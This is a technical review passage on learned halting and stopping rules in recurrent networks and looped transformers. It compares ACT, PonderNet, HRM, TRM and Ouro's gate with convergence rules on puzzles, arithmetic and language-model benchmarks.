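An experimenter can tune a fixed number of updates to the training problems, so a halting unit should have more of an advantage when harder problems turn up later. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* with two visual puzzles. In one, the network decides whether two discs lie at the ends of the same dashed curve, and in the other it marks the route through a maze.

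The networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 dashes and were then tested on curves of 21 and 24. The best network typically stopped after four to six updates on the shortest curves and took up to nine on the longest. It was right on 93% of the 21-dash curves and 86% of the 24-dash curves, where guessing would give 50%. In the mazes, the number of updates correlated strongly with the length of the correct route, even in mazes larger than any in training. The halting unit had therefore generalized beyond the difficulty levels it saw in training.

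The same network could still stop on a wrong answer, and in the largest mazes it marked the route correctly only half the time. Its halting unit, unlike Graves's, computed a score at every location in the image and used the highest one, so a high score in one part could push the whole network towards stopping while other parts were still changing.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared learned halting with a convergence rule, which stopped a network when its state changed by less than a tenth as much as it had at the first update. With this rule, accuracy on the longer curves was 50%, no better than guessing. On the smaller of the two new maze sizes, accuracy was 50%, compared with 87% for the best network with a halting unit. On the larger, it was 21%, compared with 50%. But the researchers applied the rule to a different type of recurrent network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect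 of the halting method.

For that type of network alone, running the same number of updates as in training gave 64% and 58% on the longer curves, and 16% and 5% in the larger mazes. The convergence rule was therefore worse than a fixed number of updates on curves but much better in mazes.

The researchers suggest that the convergence rule can stop the network too early, when its output is stable but wrong. In a maze, for example, the network's first few outputs mark no route and hardly change. This danger is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the rule failed completely on curves and helped in mazes. They also point out that some good recurrent networks never settle, which is a problem for a convergence rule but not for learned halting.

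The time penalty may lead a halting unit to stop too soon on inputs harder than those it was trained on. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, argue that ACT's pressure to stop early limits recurrent networks on noisy photographs. A network they trained with mild noise needed 6 updates to reach 60% accuracy at a medium noise level, and 13 at a high one.

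Their alternative is to give the network a second task whose answer is always known. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network identify both the angle and the object. The program can check the angles without knowing what the images show, and it uses the update at which the network gets the most angles right. This should work as long as the two tasks become harder together. But the procedure as they describe it counts correct angles across the whole test set, so it chooses one stopping point for all the images and can't give a difficult image more time than an easy one.

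## PonderNet and halting units trained on correctness

ACT scores a network only on the weighted average of its outputs. *PonderNet*, a 2021 method from three DeepMind researchers, scores each step's output separately and takes the output of the step where the network stops as the answer. In some later puzzle-solving networks, the halting unit is trained directly on whether the current answer is correct.

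### The chance of stopping now

In PonderNet, each halting value is the probability that the network stops at that step, given that it hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is therefore

pₙ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ₋₁) × hₙ

With halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the network stops at the first step with probability 0.1. It reaches the second step with probability 0.9 and stops there with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It reaches the third with probability 0.63 and stops there with probability 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.441. It continues to a fourth step with the remaining probability of 0.189. With these values, ACT would always stop at the third step.

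After each step, a random draw determines whether the trained network stops. The same input can therefore have different ponder times on different runs, even if the network goes through the same states. This randomness makes the ponder time of any one run a noisier signal than the halting values.

Training doesn't involve random draws. The network runs up to a maximum number of steps, which was 20 in the parity experiments, and the last step can receive any probability left over. Training then minimizes

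p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N + β × D

where Lₙ is the loss of the output at step n, N is the last step and β is a small weight. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a distribution that the experimenter chooses in advance, called the prior. The prior is geometric, which means that the chance of stopping is the same at every step the network reaches. A prior of 0.1 corresponds to ten steps on average, and a prior of 0.5 to two.

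ACT's penalty always favors fewer updates, whereas PonderNet's discourages runs that are longer or shorter than the prior implies. It also keeps some probability on every step, so the network continues to try different stopping points during training.

### What the prediction loss teaches the unit

Suppose the network has reached step n. It either stops there with loss Lₙ, or it continues with an expected loss Cₙ, which depends on the later outputs and halting values. If Rₙ is the probability of reaching step n, the part of the prediction loss that depends on hₙ is

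Rₙ × [hₙ × Lₙ + (1 − hₙ) × Cₙ]

Raising hₙ slightly therefore changes the prediction loss, per unit of increase, by

Rₙ × (Lₙ − Cₙ)

This is negative when the current output's loss is lower than the expected loss from continuing, so training raises hₙ. When the expected loss from continuing is lower, training lowers hₙ.

For example, suppose the losses at three steps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the first two halting values are 0.1 and 0.3, and the network always stops at the third step. At the second step, continuing gives a loss of 0.2, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the halting value is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.27. At the first step, continuing gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, so the derivative is 0.9 − 0.29 = 0.61. Both derivatives are positive, so training lowers both halting values and the network learns to run longer. If the losses came in the opposite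 order, both derivatives would be negative and the network would learn to stop sooner.

The formula compares the loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing, and doesn't test whether the state is still changing. At a fixed point, the output and its loss are the same at every later step, so Lₙ equals Cₙ and the result is zero. The prediction loss then doesn't push the unit toward either stopping or continuing, so the prior determines what it learns to do. In ACT, the time penalty instead pushes the unit to stop.

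PonderNet's training also uses more of the later steps than ACT's does, because it compares each step with all later ones up to the maximum. But each later step is weighted by the probability of stopping there, so an excellent output at step 15 has little influence if the network almost always stops by step 5.

### Three steps on parity, five on longer inputs

On Graves's parity task with 64 numbers, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used about three steps. In a harder version with 96 numbers, the networks trained on inputs with 1 to 48 nonzero values and were tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect and its ponder time rose to about five steps, while ACT was no better than guessing.

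The results depended little on the prior. PonderNet failed only with a prior of 0.9, which corresponds to about 1.1 steps, and a single step isn't enough for parity. With a prior of 0.1, which corresponds to ten steps, the networks still used about three. This is unsurprising because the weight on the prior, β, was only 0.01 in these experiments. Moving from an average of ten steps to three adds only about 0.006 to the loss, which a slight advantage in the earlier predictions would outweigh.

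However, the comparison may overstate PonderNet's advantage over ACT. The researchers tried ACT with time penalties of up to 0.02 and found that it solved the original parity task at only a few of those settings. Graves's own networks did well throughout that range, so the ACT networks in the comparison probably performed worse than ACT can. The test on longer inputs also compares only the two adaptive methods, so it doesn't show whether a network that always made five updates would have done just as well, as Fojo and colleagues' results on the original task might suggest.

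*PonderNet* also tests its method on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short stories, and compares it with the Universal Transformer, a network that repeats the same layers and uses ACT to decide when to stop. Both solved all 20 tasks, but the paper reports 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. Their average errors were 0.15% and 0.29%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

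Another task required the networks to link two separately stored facts, for instance that picture A goes with B and that B goes with C. On questions about A and C, PonderNet was right 97.9% of the time and the Universal Transformer 85.6%. The two were about equally good at recalling a pair they had seen together. PonderNet's advantage seems to come from better stopping on questions that need more steps, but the PonderNet version also had an extra memory, which could explain some of the difference.

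### When learned halting collapses

In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found PonderNet-style halting much less reliable. They trained looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They ran each method many times with different starting weights and training data.

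| How training chose the number of loops | Average accuracy on longer sums | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 points |
| At random within 5 of 20 | 34.2% | 4.7 points |
| PonderNet-style halting | 29.4% | 15.1 points |
| Kuo and colleagues' learned halting | 45.0% | 2.7 points |

The PonderNet-style networks were sensitive to the order of the training data. Their halting often collapsed, with nearly all the probability of stopping falling on one step. If that step is the same for every input, the halting unit carries no information about what the network is doing.

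Kuo and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the collapse. In PonderNet's loss, pₙ also determines how strongly training improves the output at step n. If a step happens to get a slightly higher stopping probability early in training, its output therefore improves more. By the formula above, training then raises its halting value further.

The collapse can damage the computation as well as the choice of when to stop. The accuracies in the table count a sum as solved if the answer was right after at least one of the tested numbers of loops. A network that reached the right answer but stopped at the wrong time would still score well, so the low scores mean many networks never reached the right answer.

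Kuo and colleagues' own method uses the same kind of halting probabilities but draws a single stopping step for each example. Training improves only the output at that step, rewards the halting unit when the loss there is low, and adds a small bonus for keeping the stopping step unpredictable. Without the bonus, this method collapsed too, and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The PonderNet-style version collapsed even with such a bonus. The original PonderNet uses its geometric prior partly to prevent collapse, so this result may not fully apply to it.

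Another approach leaves the main network unchanged so that the halting unit can't disturb it. In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) train a small controller that reads the internal state of an already trained language model. The controller either lets the model produce its next piece of text or nudges the state in a fixed direction associated with step-by-step reasoning. Its reward rises with accuracy and falls with the amount of computation. The controller can still collapse, so the reward also includes a term that penalizes repetition.

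### Rewarding a correct answer

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a network for Sudokus, mazes and grid puzzles, with a halting unit trained on whether the network's answers were correct. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module that updates several times for each update of a slow one. A few of these cycles make up one pass, which ends with a complete answer. HRM can then carry its state into another pass, which may improve the answer.

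The halting unit takes weighted sums of the slow module's activity and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. The training target for the halt value is 1 if the current answer is correct in every cell and 0 otherwise. The target for the continue value is the larger of the two values the unit produces after the next pass. The network halts when the halt value is higher than the continue value, or when it reaches the maximum number of passes. During training, the network must sometimes run for a random minimum number of passes, so that the unit is also trained on longer runs.

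The halt value estimates the chance that the current answer is right, and the continue value estimates the chance of ending with a right answer after more passes. As in PonderNet, the unit compares the prospects of stopping and continuing, so it can stop the network even when the halt value is low, for example at 0.05 if the continue value is 0.04.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drops the continue value. TRM's single two-layer network keeps a current answer and a separate set of values for working on the problem. The halting unit reads the state that holds the answer and outputs a single value h. Its loss is −ln h if the answer is right and −ln(1 − h) if it is wrong. If 80% of the answers are right among states that the unit can't tell apart, the average loss over those states is lowest when h is 0.8, so training makes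 h an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. During training, the network moves on to a new example once h exceeds 0.5.

Removing the continue value changed accuracy on difficult Sudokus only slightly, from 86.1% to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the simpler unit still decides when to halt "with relatively good accuracy". But both networks trained on only about 1,000 Sudokus and many shuffled variants of them. The networks are probably right more often on those puzzles than on new ones, so a halting unit trained on them may overestimate the chance that an answer to a new puzzle is correct.

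The three halting units would respond differently to a digit that is impossible to predict. Any guess has a 10% chance of being right, and further computation can't raise that chance. PonderNet's prediction loss is the same at every step, so the prior sets the ponder time. HRM's two values should both be about 0.1, so small estimation errors decide when it stops. TRM's value never exceeds one half, so it runs to the limit. A long ponder time in TRM therefore suggests that the network is unlikely to be right, whereas in PonderNet it can mean that further steps are likely to help.

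### Whether these units are used at test time

The papers disagree on whether HRM's halting unit does anything after training. Wang and colleagues say that it ends the computation and saves a lot of computing with little effect on accuracy. They also report that HRM solves more Sudokus when they raise the maximum number of passes after training. Jolicoeur-Martineau, who examined the official code, says that HRM halts early only during training and always makes all 16 passes at test time to get the best results.

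In training, halting lets the program move on to another puzzle sooner. HRM averaged fewer than two passes per example on the difficult Sudokus, so it trained on many more examples in the same time. If Jolicoeur-Martineau is right about the tests, the halting unit's estimate had no effect on HRM's test answers.

More recent studies do use halting at test time. With the settings in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), a related network runs until it halts or reaches a limit, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes HRM as working the same way.

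### Right answers without a fixed point

Wang and colleagues' training method assumes that HRM reaches a fixed point. Calculating how each weight affected the final state normally requires going back through every update, but at a fixed point the last update of each module is enough for an approximation, which saves a great deal of memory. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with an example in which the residuals generally shrink.

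Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that the residuals in this example stay clearly above zero. The example uses seven fast updates per cycle and seven cycles, but the experiments use two of each. The method therefore treats the network as settled after only four module updates, though it probably hasn't settled by then.

TRM doesn't need the assumption, because its training backpropagates through a full cycle of updates. This raised its accuracy on the difficult Sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried forcing the network to reach a fixed point, which slowed training and worsened the results. So a network can have the right answer, and its halting unit can often detect that, while its state is still changing.

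ARC Prize's independent analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, also suggests that HRM's success depends on repeated attempts to improve its answer. ARC Prize tested the model on grid puzzles from its ARC-AGI benchmark and found that the fast and slow modules made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. The outer loop, which passes the answer back for further improvement, mattered much more, especially during training. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, training the network to improve its answer over several passes raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the two modules raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

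Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can also move away from a correct answer. On the difficult Sudokus it was trained for, HRM kept the solution once it had found it. On easy Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the solution within the first passes and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answers stayed stable on only about 75% of the easy puzzles. In a few cases it never found the solution, even with one cell missing, because nothing in its design prevents it from changing the given digits.

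Ren and Liu attribute this to the training examples, which were all very hard puzzles, so HRM was rarely trained to leave a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some missing digits filled in, the drift disappeared, and accuracy on the difficult puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

A good halting unit would be especially useful on these easy puzzles. If the answer is correct now but will be wrong later, the target for the halt value is 1 and the continue value should be lower, which favors stopping. When a correct answer is stable, both targets are close to 1 and stopping makes no difference. But HRM's unit learned from the same hard puzzles as the rest of the network, so it had few opportunities to learn to stop before the answer drifts.

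### Wrong answers that stay put

Averaged over many Sudokus, HRM's error falls smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many passes, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. Ren and Liu describe four patterns. They didn't test a convergence rule, so the last column of the table is deduced from how such a rule works.

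| What the state does | Final answer | What a convergence rule would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the solution within a few passes and stays | Right | Stop early with the right answer |
| Lingers in one place, then jumps to the solution | Right | Possibly stop too soon, with a wrong answer |
| Wanders or alternates between states | Wrong | Run to the limit |
| Comes to rest away from the solution | Wrong | Stop with a wrong answer |

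In one puzzle, HRM had two mapped resting places, one right and one wrong. It solved the puzzle in one or two passes when started nearer the right one, but when started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and variable number of passes, sometimes until the last pass.

HRM runs that linger in a wrong state and eventually escape can't have been caught in an attractor, although Ren and Liu call these wrong states false attractors. HRM's update is deterministic and the puzzle doesn't change, so a state in the basin of a wrong attractor could never reach the solution. A state that lingers and then jumps more likely passed near a saddle or a slow point. We can't distinguish such a state from a permanently trapped one by observing a limited number of passes.

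*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives a stronger demonstration that wrong attractors exist. It studies small networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudokus and gives computer-assisted proofs for 51 cases in which the network has an attractor that corresponds to a wrong answer. As the input changes gradually, each attractor merges with a nearby unstable fixed point, and both disappear. So whether a wrong answer is stable can depend on how the puzzle is presented to the network.

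*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps only if the network tends to correct its errors. If the network tends to stabilize them, further steps make a wrong answer look more settled.

A program can detect most wrong Sudoku answers without having the solution. Ren and Liu count how often a digit appears more than once in a row, column or box. This count is zero for a legal grid. At the wrong resting place they mapped, the count is slightly lower than in the immediate surroundings, and on the way to the solution it rises a little before falling to zero. They suggest that HRM may behave as if it were reducing such a count and getting stuck, but caution that it is too early to say that it does.

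A checker based on this count would reject a wrong grid however long the network had been at rest. It would also have to compare the grid with the original puzzle, since HRM can produce a legal grid that changes one of the given digits. Sudoku's rules make answers unusually easy to check, but a halting unit has to learn to recognize right answers from the state alone.

### Choosing between several attempts

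Ren and Liu used HRM's halting unit to filter its answers. They gave HRM several versions of each Sudoku with the digits relabeled, for example with every 3 and 7 swapped. HRM treats each version as a new puzzle, though a person would consider them the same. They also ran copies of the network saved at ten points during training. They counted any attempt that didn't halt within the limit as a failure and took the most common answer among the rest. Relabeling alone raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the saved copies and the easier training puzzles raised it to 96.9%.

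These results combine the effects of the filter and the vote, so they don't show how much the halting unit contributed. Ren and Liu's use of a vote suggests that HRM sometimes halts on wrong answers, because if every halted attempt were right, one would be enough.

More direct evidence comes from methods that select one of several attempts. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes running a group of networks on the same Sudoku and taking the answer of whichever halts first, which solved 97% of the difficult puzzles. A single network trained to make four attempts at once solved 96.9%. In another method, random noise sends copies of TRM along different paths and the halting unit selects among them, which raised accuracy to 98.75%.

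The attempts being compared are all at the same puzzle, so its difficulty can't explain why one halts before another. If halting carried no information about which attempt was right, using it to choose among them would give only their average accuracy. An ordinary TRM solves 87.4% of these Sudokus. Some of the improvement over that could come from better individual attempts, since these methods also change how the networks are trained or run. But unless that explains all of the improvement, the halting unit detects something about how a particular attempt is going, not just how hard the puzzle is.

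## Convergence rules compared with learned gates in looped transformers

A halting unit can detect something about how an attempt is going, but not necessarily whether the state has settled. Looped transformers allow a direct test of this, because an engineer can run the same network with either its learned halting unit, called a gate in this field, or a hand-written stopping rule. Most of the networks tested are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can run a different number of loops for each token.

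### Four signals from the same loop

After each loop, the network has a new state, and an output layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. A stopping rule can use any of four signals:

- State displacement is the size of the difference between the new state and the previous one. It equals the residual of the previous state. Some rules use the angle between the two states instead, which ignores their length.
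- Output change compares the new probabilities with the previous ones, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- Output certainty depends only on the current probabilities. Common measures are the highest probability, the entropy (which is low when one token has nearly all the probability) and the margin, which is the difference between the two highest raw scores.
- The gate's output is a number computed from the current state with learned weights.

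Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after one loop, and 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 after the next. The highest probability has risen by 0.3, the entropy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.38, and the output change is 0.23. If another loop leaves the probabilities as they are, the output change drops to zero, but the prediction is no more certain.

If the next token is a random digit, each digit keeps a probability of about 0.1, so a convergence rule on the output stops almost immediately, while a confidence rule runs to the loop limit. The output can also be nearly constant while the state is still moving. With two candidates, for example, a logit margin of 10 gives the leader a probability of 0.99995. Doubling the margin may require a large movement of the state but hardly changes the probability.

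A learned gate or a rule based on certainty can stop a network after its first loop, but a convergence rule needs at least two loops because it measures the change between them. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a scheduler that needs each decision one loop in advance, so the earliest possible stop is after two loops for a gate and three for a convergence rule.

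### Stopping when the output stops changing

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applies a convergence rule to the output of Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and no learned gate. Huginn stops looping on a token when the divergence between two successive outputs falls below 0.0005, a rule that required no training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it took an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation test slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

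Huginn normally starts each token from a random state. When it started from the final state of the previous token instead, it needed one or two fewer loops on average. The loop count therefore depends on the starting state as well as the token.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measured displacement in the same model. The paper counts a token as settled once the relative change in its state falls below 2% and stays there for the rest of the run. Tokens settled after different numbers of loops, and some settled before tokens that came earlier in the text. A token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of loops it took to settle.

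### Ouro's gate

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate trained for Ouro, a pair of language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run up to four loops. The gate is a linear halting unit whose values have the same meaning as PonderNet's. Ouro stops at the first loop where the cumulative halting probability reaches a threshold q, instead of using a random draw as PonderNet does. For example, halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 give cumulative probabilities of 0.1, 0.37 and 0.81, so the model stops at the second loop if q is 0.3 and at the third if q is 0.5.

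In the first stage of training, the gate and the language model learn together. The loss is PonderNet's, except that the prior gives every loop the same probability. Zhu and colleagues explain that without this prior, the stopping probabilities would concentrate on the last loop, because later loops usually predict better and so receive more probability and training.

In the second stage, the language model is frozen and only the gate learns. For each token, the program calculates I, the amount by which the latest loop lowered the prediction loss, or zero if the loss didn't fall. The gate's target probability for continuing is

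σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

If the loop lowered the loss by 0.1, the target for continuing is 0.99. I is never negative, so this target is never below 0.44, and the target for stopping is never above 0.56. Zhu and colleagues describe the target for continuing as close to 0 when the model should stop, but their formula can't produce a value that low. A lower q can compensate for this.

The second stage therefore trains the gate to estimate, from the current state alone, whether the loop that just finished improved the prediction of the correct token. This makes the gate close to a learned convergence detector, but its training target depends on whether the prediction improved, not on whether the state stopped changing. A loop that makes the prediction worse gets the same target as one that changes nothing.

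Zhu and colleagues compared the stopping methods on a single benchmark, MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate reached 66% accuracy after both stages of training and about 64% after the first stage alone. A displacement rule came within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate at two to three loops. The second stage gave the gate an advantage at every average loop count, but a simple measure of displacement provided most of the benefit.

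### An answer that is ready before the state is still

A gate trained together with a network helps to shape the states it reads, because its stopping probabilities also weight each loop's loss. This matters for the same-order theories discussed later. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated reading from shaping by training some networks without a gate and giving each loop's loss a fixed weight. One version weights all six loops equally. Another favors early loops, with weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 for the first five and the remaining 0.17 for the last.

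The main task was arithmetic modulo 23, where the answer is the remainder after division by 23. The expression "+ × 3 8 5" stands for 3 × 8 + 5, which is 29, so the answer is 6. Expressions had up to ten operations. The researchers chose stopping thresholds on one set of 50,000 expressions and tested them on another. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Loops favored in training | Gate during training | What stops the network | Average loops for 95% accuracy | Average loops for 98% accuracy |
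|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Same loop for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Early | None | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Early | Linear | The gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Early | Two-layer | The gate | 3.58 | Not reached |
| None | None | Same loop for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| None | None | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| None | Linear | The gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| None | Two-layer | The gate | 4.30 | Not reached |

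At 95% accuracy, networks trained without a gate and run without adaptive stopping did about as well as jointly trained networks using their gates. Stopping the gate-free networks based on the margin cut their loops by nearly half. The researchers picked the best regularization strength for each gate, so the comparison doesn't put the gates at a disadvantage. In these averages, a larger gate improves the results only slightly in one case and worsens them in the other, although Popescu and colleagues write that it improves them.

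A separate timing test compared several rules on one network trained without a gate. The network's answer was ready long before its state settled. Confidence rules stopped the network after an average of 1.26 loops with 100% accuracy. A rule based on output change needed 2.32 loops and was 99.9% accurate. The displacement rule needed 5.80 of the six loops, was 99.5% accurate, and took longer than running every loop without a rule.

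A rule that measures change needs at least two loops, so it could not have averaged 1.26. This minimum explains much of the difference between the certainty and output-change rules, but little of the displacement rule's delay. The displacement rule averaged 5.80 loops, so between 5% and 20% of the inputs must have stopped before the sixth. Accuracy still fell by about half a percentage point, which means the rule was not simply too strict, because it stopped a few inputs too soon while running most for too long.

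Displacement also tracked difficulty least closely. In the networks that favored early loops, the correlation with the number of operations was 0.98 for entropy and margin, 0.87 for output change and 0.69 for displacement, though the displacement figure varied widely between runs. Displacement may have correlated less because the researchers measured it on a pooled version of the state. If the pooling covers all positions in the expression, positions that no longer affect the answer could keep displacement high.

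The gap between gates and simple rules was smaller on a parity task with strings of up to 40 bits. With equal weights, a confidence rule reached 99.6% accuracy after 1.30 loops on average. Jointly trained networks were just as accurate, but took 1.77 loops with a linear gate and 2.37 with a two-layer gate. Joint training therefore doesn't always make a network less accurate.

### New gates for frozen networks

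A gate may perform badly because it uses the states poorly or because the states themselves are poor. To find out which, Popescu and colleagues froze networks they had trained on the arithmetic task and fitted new gates to them. These gates couldn't change the states or the outputs.

On the networks trained without a gate, the new gates nearly matched the accuracy of the final loop while using far fewer loops, although the simple rules did about as well. On the networks trained jointly with a gate, a new gate was no better than the original. The main problem was therefore the states that joint training had produced.

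The timing test supports the same conclusion. A jointly trained network got only 76.1% of expressions right even after all six loops. Its gate stopped it after 1.59 loops on average, which lowered accuracy only slightly, to 75.4%.

The new gates did better when trained with PonderNet's loss than with a target modeled on Ouro's second stage. Gates trained with the Ouro-style target stopped later. If the researchers kept Ouro's constants, the cap of 0.56 on the stopping target may have contributed to this delay.

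Two other recent designs also separate the gate from the network it reads, so they don't depend on the gate improving the network's states during training. In *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026), the gate learns to weigh the extra computation of more loops against how closely the current prediction matches the final one, and training the gate can't change the model. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) adds a probe to a frozen model.

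### Mixed results on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues also tested both sizes of Ouro on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, they compared Ouro's gate with the best of several simple rules. The simple rule was both more accurate and faster in three combinations. In three others, the gate used fewer loops and was at least as accurate. In the remaining six, one was more accurate and the other used fewer loops.

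The differences in accuracy were small, at most 1.8 percentage points, and the largest favored the gate. The simple rules also had an advantage, because the researchers could choose among several of them for each benchmark but had only one gate. On MMLU, the gate did slightly better than the best rule in the smaller model and slightly worse in the larger one. This is compatible with the small advantage Zhu and colleagues reported.

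In eight of the twelve combinations, the best simple rule measured how the state moved, usually by its angle. The arithmetic result therefore doesn't generalize to all looped transformers. Displacement was nearly useless for saving loops in a network that could often answer after one loop, but it was competitive in a language model that usually needed three or four.

The researchers repeated the test on versions of Ouro trained further for reasoning. They write that a simple rule was best in seven of twelve cases, though their detailed results show eight. The best rule again differed between benchmarks, so an engineer would need test questions with known answers to choose one.

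### Settling token by token

In the study that compared a convergence rule with a linear reader of single states, Logan trained a 57-million-parameter language model without a gate. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of eight. The model starts from random noise and receives the input again at every loop, which encourages it to settle into a state that depends on the input rather than on the number of loops.

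From loop 2 to loop 16, the average output change fell from 0.39 to 0.0000085, and the average displacement fell from 24.7 to 0.030. Output change fell much faster partly because it is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two nearly equal sets of probabilities is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between them. From loop 2 to loop 8, displacement fell by a factor of 27 and output change by a factor of about 720, close to 27². In this model, unlike the arithmetic network, the state and the output settle together.

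Some tokens took more loops to settle than others. Logan writes that the median token had settled by loop 6, but the detailed results show 72.7% of tokens still changing at that point. That share fell to 33% at loop 7 and 10% at loop 8. Under the convergence rule, the model averaged 3.58 loops on spaces and 4.25 on words. Numbers needed fewer loops than words in this model but more in a smaller one trained on children's stories, so the ranking depends on the text.

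Logan reports that the convergence rule matched the quality of eight loops after an average of 4.94, a 38% reduction. The match was approximate, and stopping every token at the same loop worked nearly as well. Running eight loops for every token gave a loss of 3.189. At an average of five loops, the rule gave 3.192 and a uniform five loops gave 3.199. The rule's advantage was clearer at three loops, where its loss was 3.231 compared with 3.272 for uniform stopping. The reduction didn't save any computation, because Logan's program ran every loop for every token and ignored the later results.

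The linear reader needed 7.99 loops to match eight-loop quality, so it saved almost no computation. At an average of five loops, its loss was 3.268, higher than the loss from giving every token five loops.

These results come from one training run of a small model by an independent researcher. The smaller story model gave the same ranking of the two methods, and Logan has released the code and the main model for others to check. Evidence from Huginn, a model about 60 times larger, supports the finding that tokens settle at different times, but it doesn't test whether a convergence rule beats a learned reader.

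### Why the fitted gates performed differently

Popescu and colleagues found that gates fitted to frozen networks can work well, while Logan found that a linear reader of a frozen network saves nothing. One likely reason is that they used different training targets. Logan trained the linear reader to detect whether the most probable token would still change. If the correct token stays the most probable while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the computation counts as finished under this target. But the loss, by which Logan judged the reader, falls from 0.92 to 0.51. The convergence rule detects this change because it compares all the probabilities. Popescu and colleagues trained their better gates on the prediction loss.

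The tasks also differ. Each arithmetic expression has one correct answer, so a network that has finished is usually certain, and a gate can detect that certainty from a single state. Ordinary text often has many plausible next words. A loss of 3.2 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 4%, so Logan's model must often finish a computation without becoming certain. A gate would have to recognize that the state has stopped changing at many different levels of certainty, which is harder from a single state, particularly if the gate computes a weighted sum.

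The training also differed. Popescu's networks were trained to give useful answers after every loop, which may have made finished and unfinished states easier to separate. Logan's model received feedback only on the last loop of each training run, although the number of loops varied between runs.

Fitting a gate with PonderNet's loss to Logan's released model would help separate these explanations. If the gate still saved no computation, the choice of target could not be the main reason. A two-layer gate would also show whether the limit comes from reading a single state or from reading it with a weighted sum.

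### Networks that learn to settle

A convergence rule is useful only if the network's state settles at the right time, which depends on training. Logan trained a small model with exactly four loops. Its loss was 1.97 after four loops but 2.50 after sixteen. A matching model was trained with a varying number of loops, and its loss stayed at about 1.88 from four loops to sixteen. Kuo and colleagues found a similar effect in binary addition, where the predicted sums stopped changing sooner when the number of loops varied during training.

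Ouro, which was limited to four loops for most of its training, gets worse when it runs longer. The smaller model's accuracy on MMLU falls from 67.5% after four loops to 64.5% after eight. The larger reasoning version falls further, from 76% to 39% on a set of olympiad problems. A small displacement within the first four loops is therefore a sign that Ouro's computation has slowed, but more loops could still change the answer.

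Adding a halting unit doesn't make a network settle. *recAMPLIFY* (2026) ran looped protein models for up to 50 loops and found that the state approached a fixed point only when a separate unit controlled the size of each update. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) uses a rule that stops the loop when successive states point in nearly the same direction, but warns that direction, magnitude and prediction loss "need not converge together."

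*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) trained networks with a penalty on the residual, which made the state settle. These networks kept their accuracy when they ran for more loops than in training. Matching networks without the penalty reached a higher peak accuracy, which then collapsed. A control penalized changes in the answer instead of changes in the state, and the benefit disappeared.

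## What a stopping signal tells the system about itself

A learned gate and a convergence rule can stop a network at the same loop for different reasons, so the stopping point alone doesn't show what information the signal carries. The signal may merely correlate with some property of the network's state, or the system may also use the signal because of that correlation. The signal may also represent the state, in which case it can be accurate or inaccurate. Each claim needs its own test because evidence of correlation is easy to mistake for evidence of representation.

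### Correlation, use and representation

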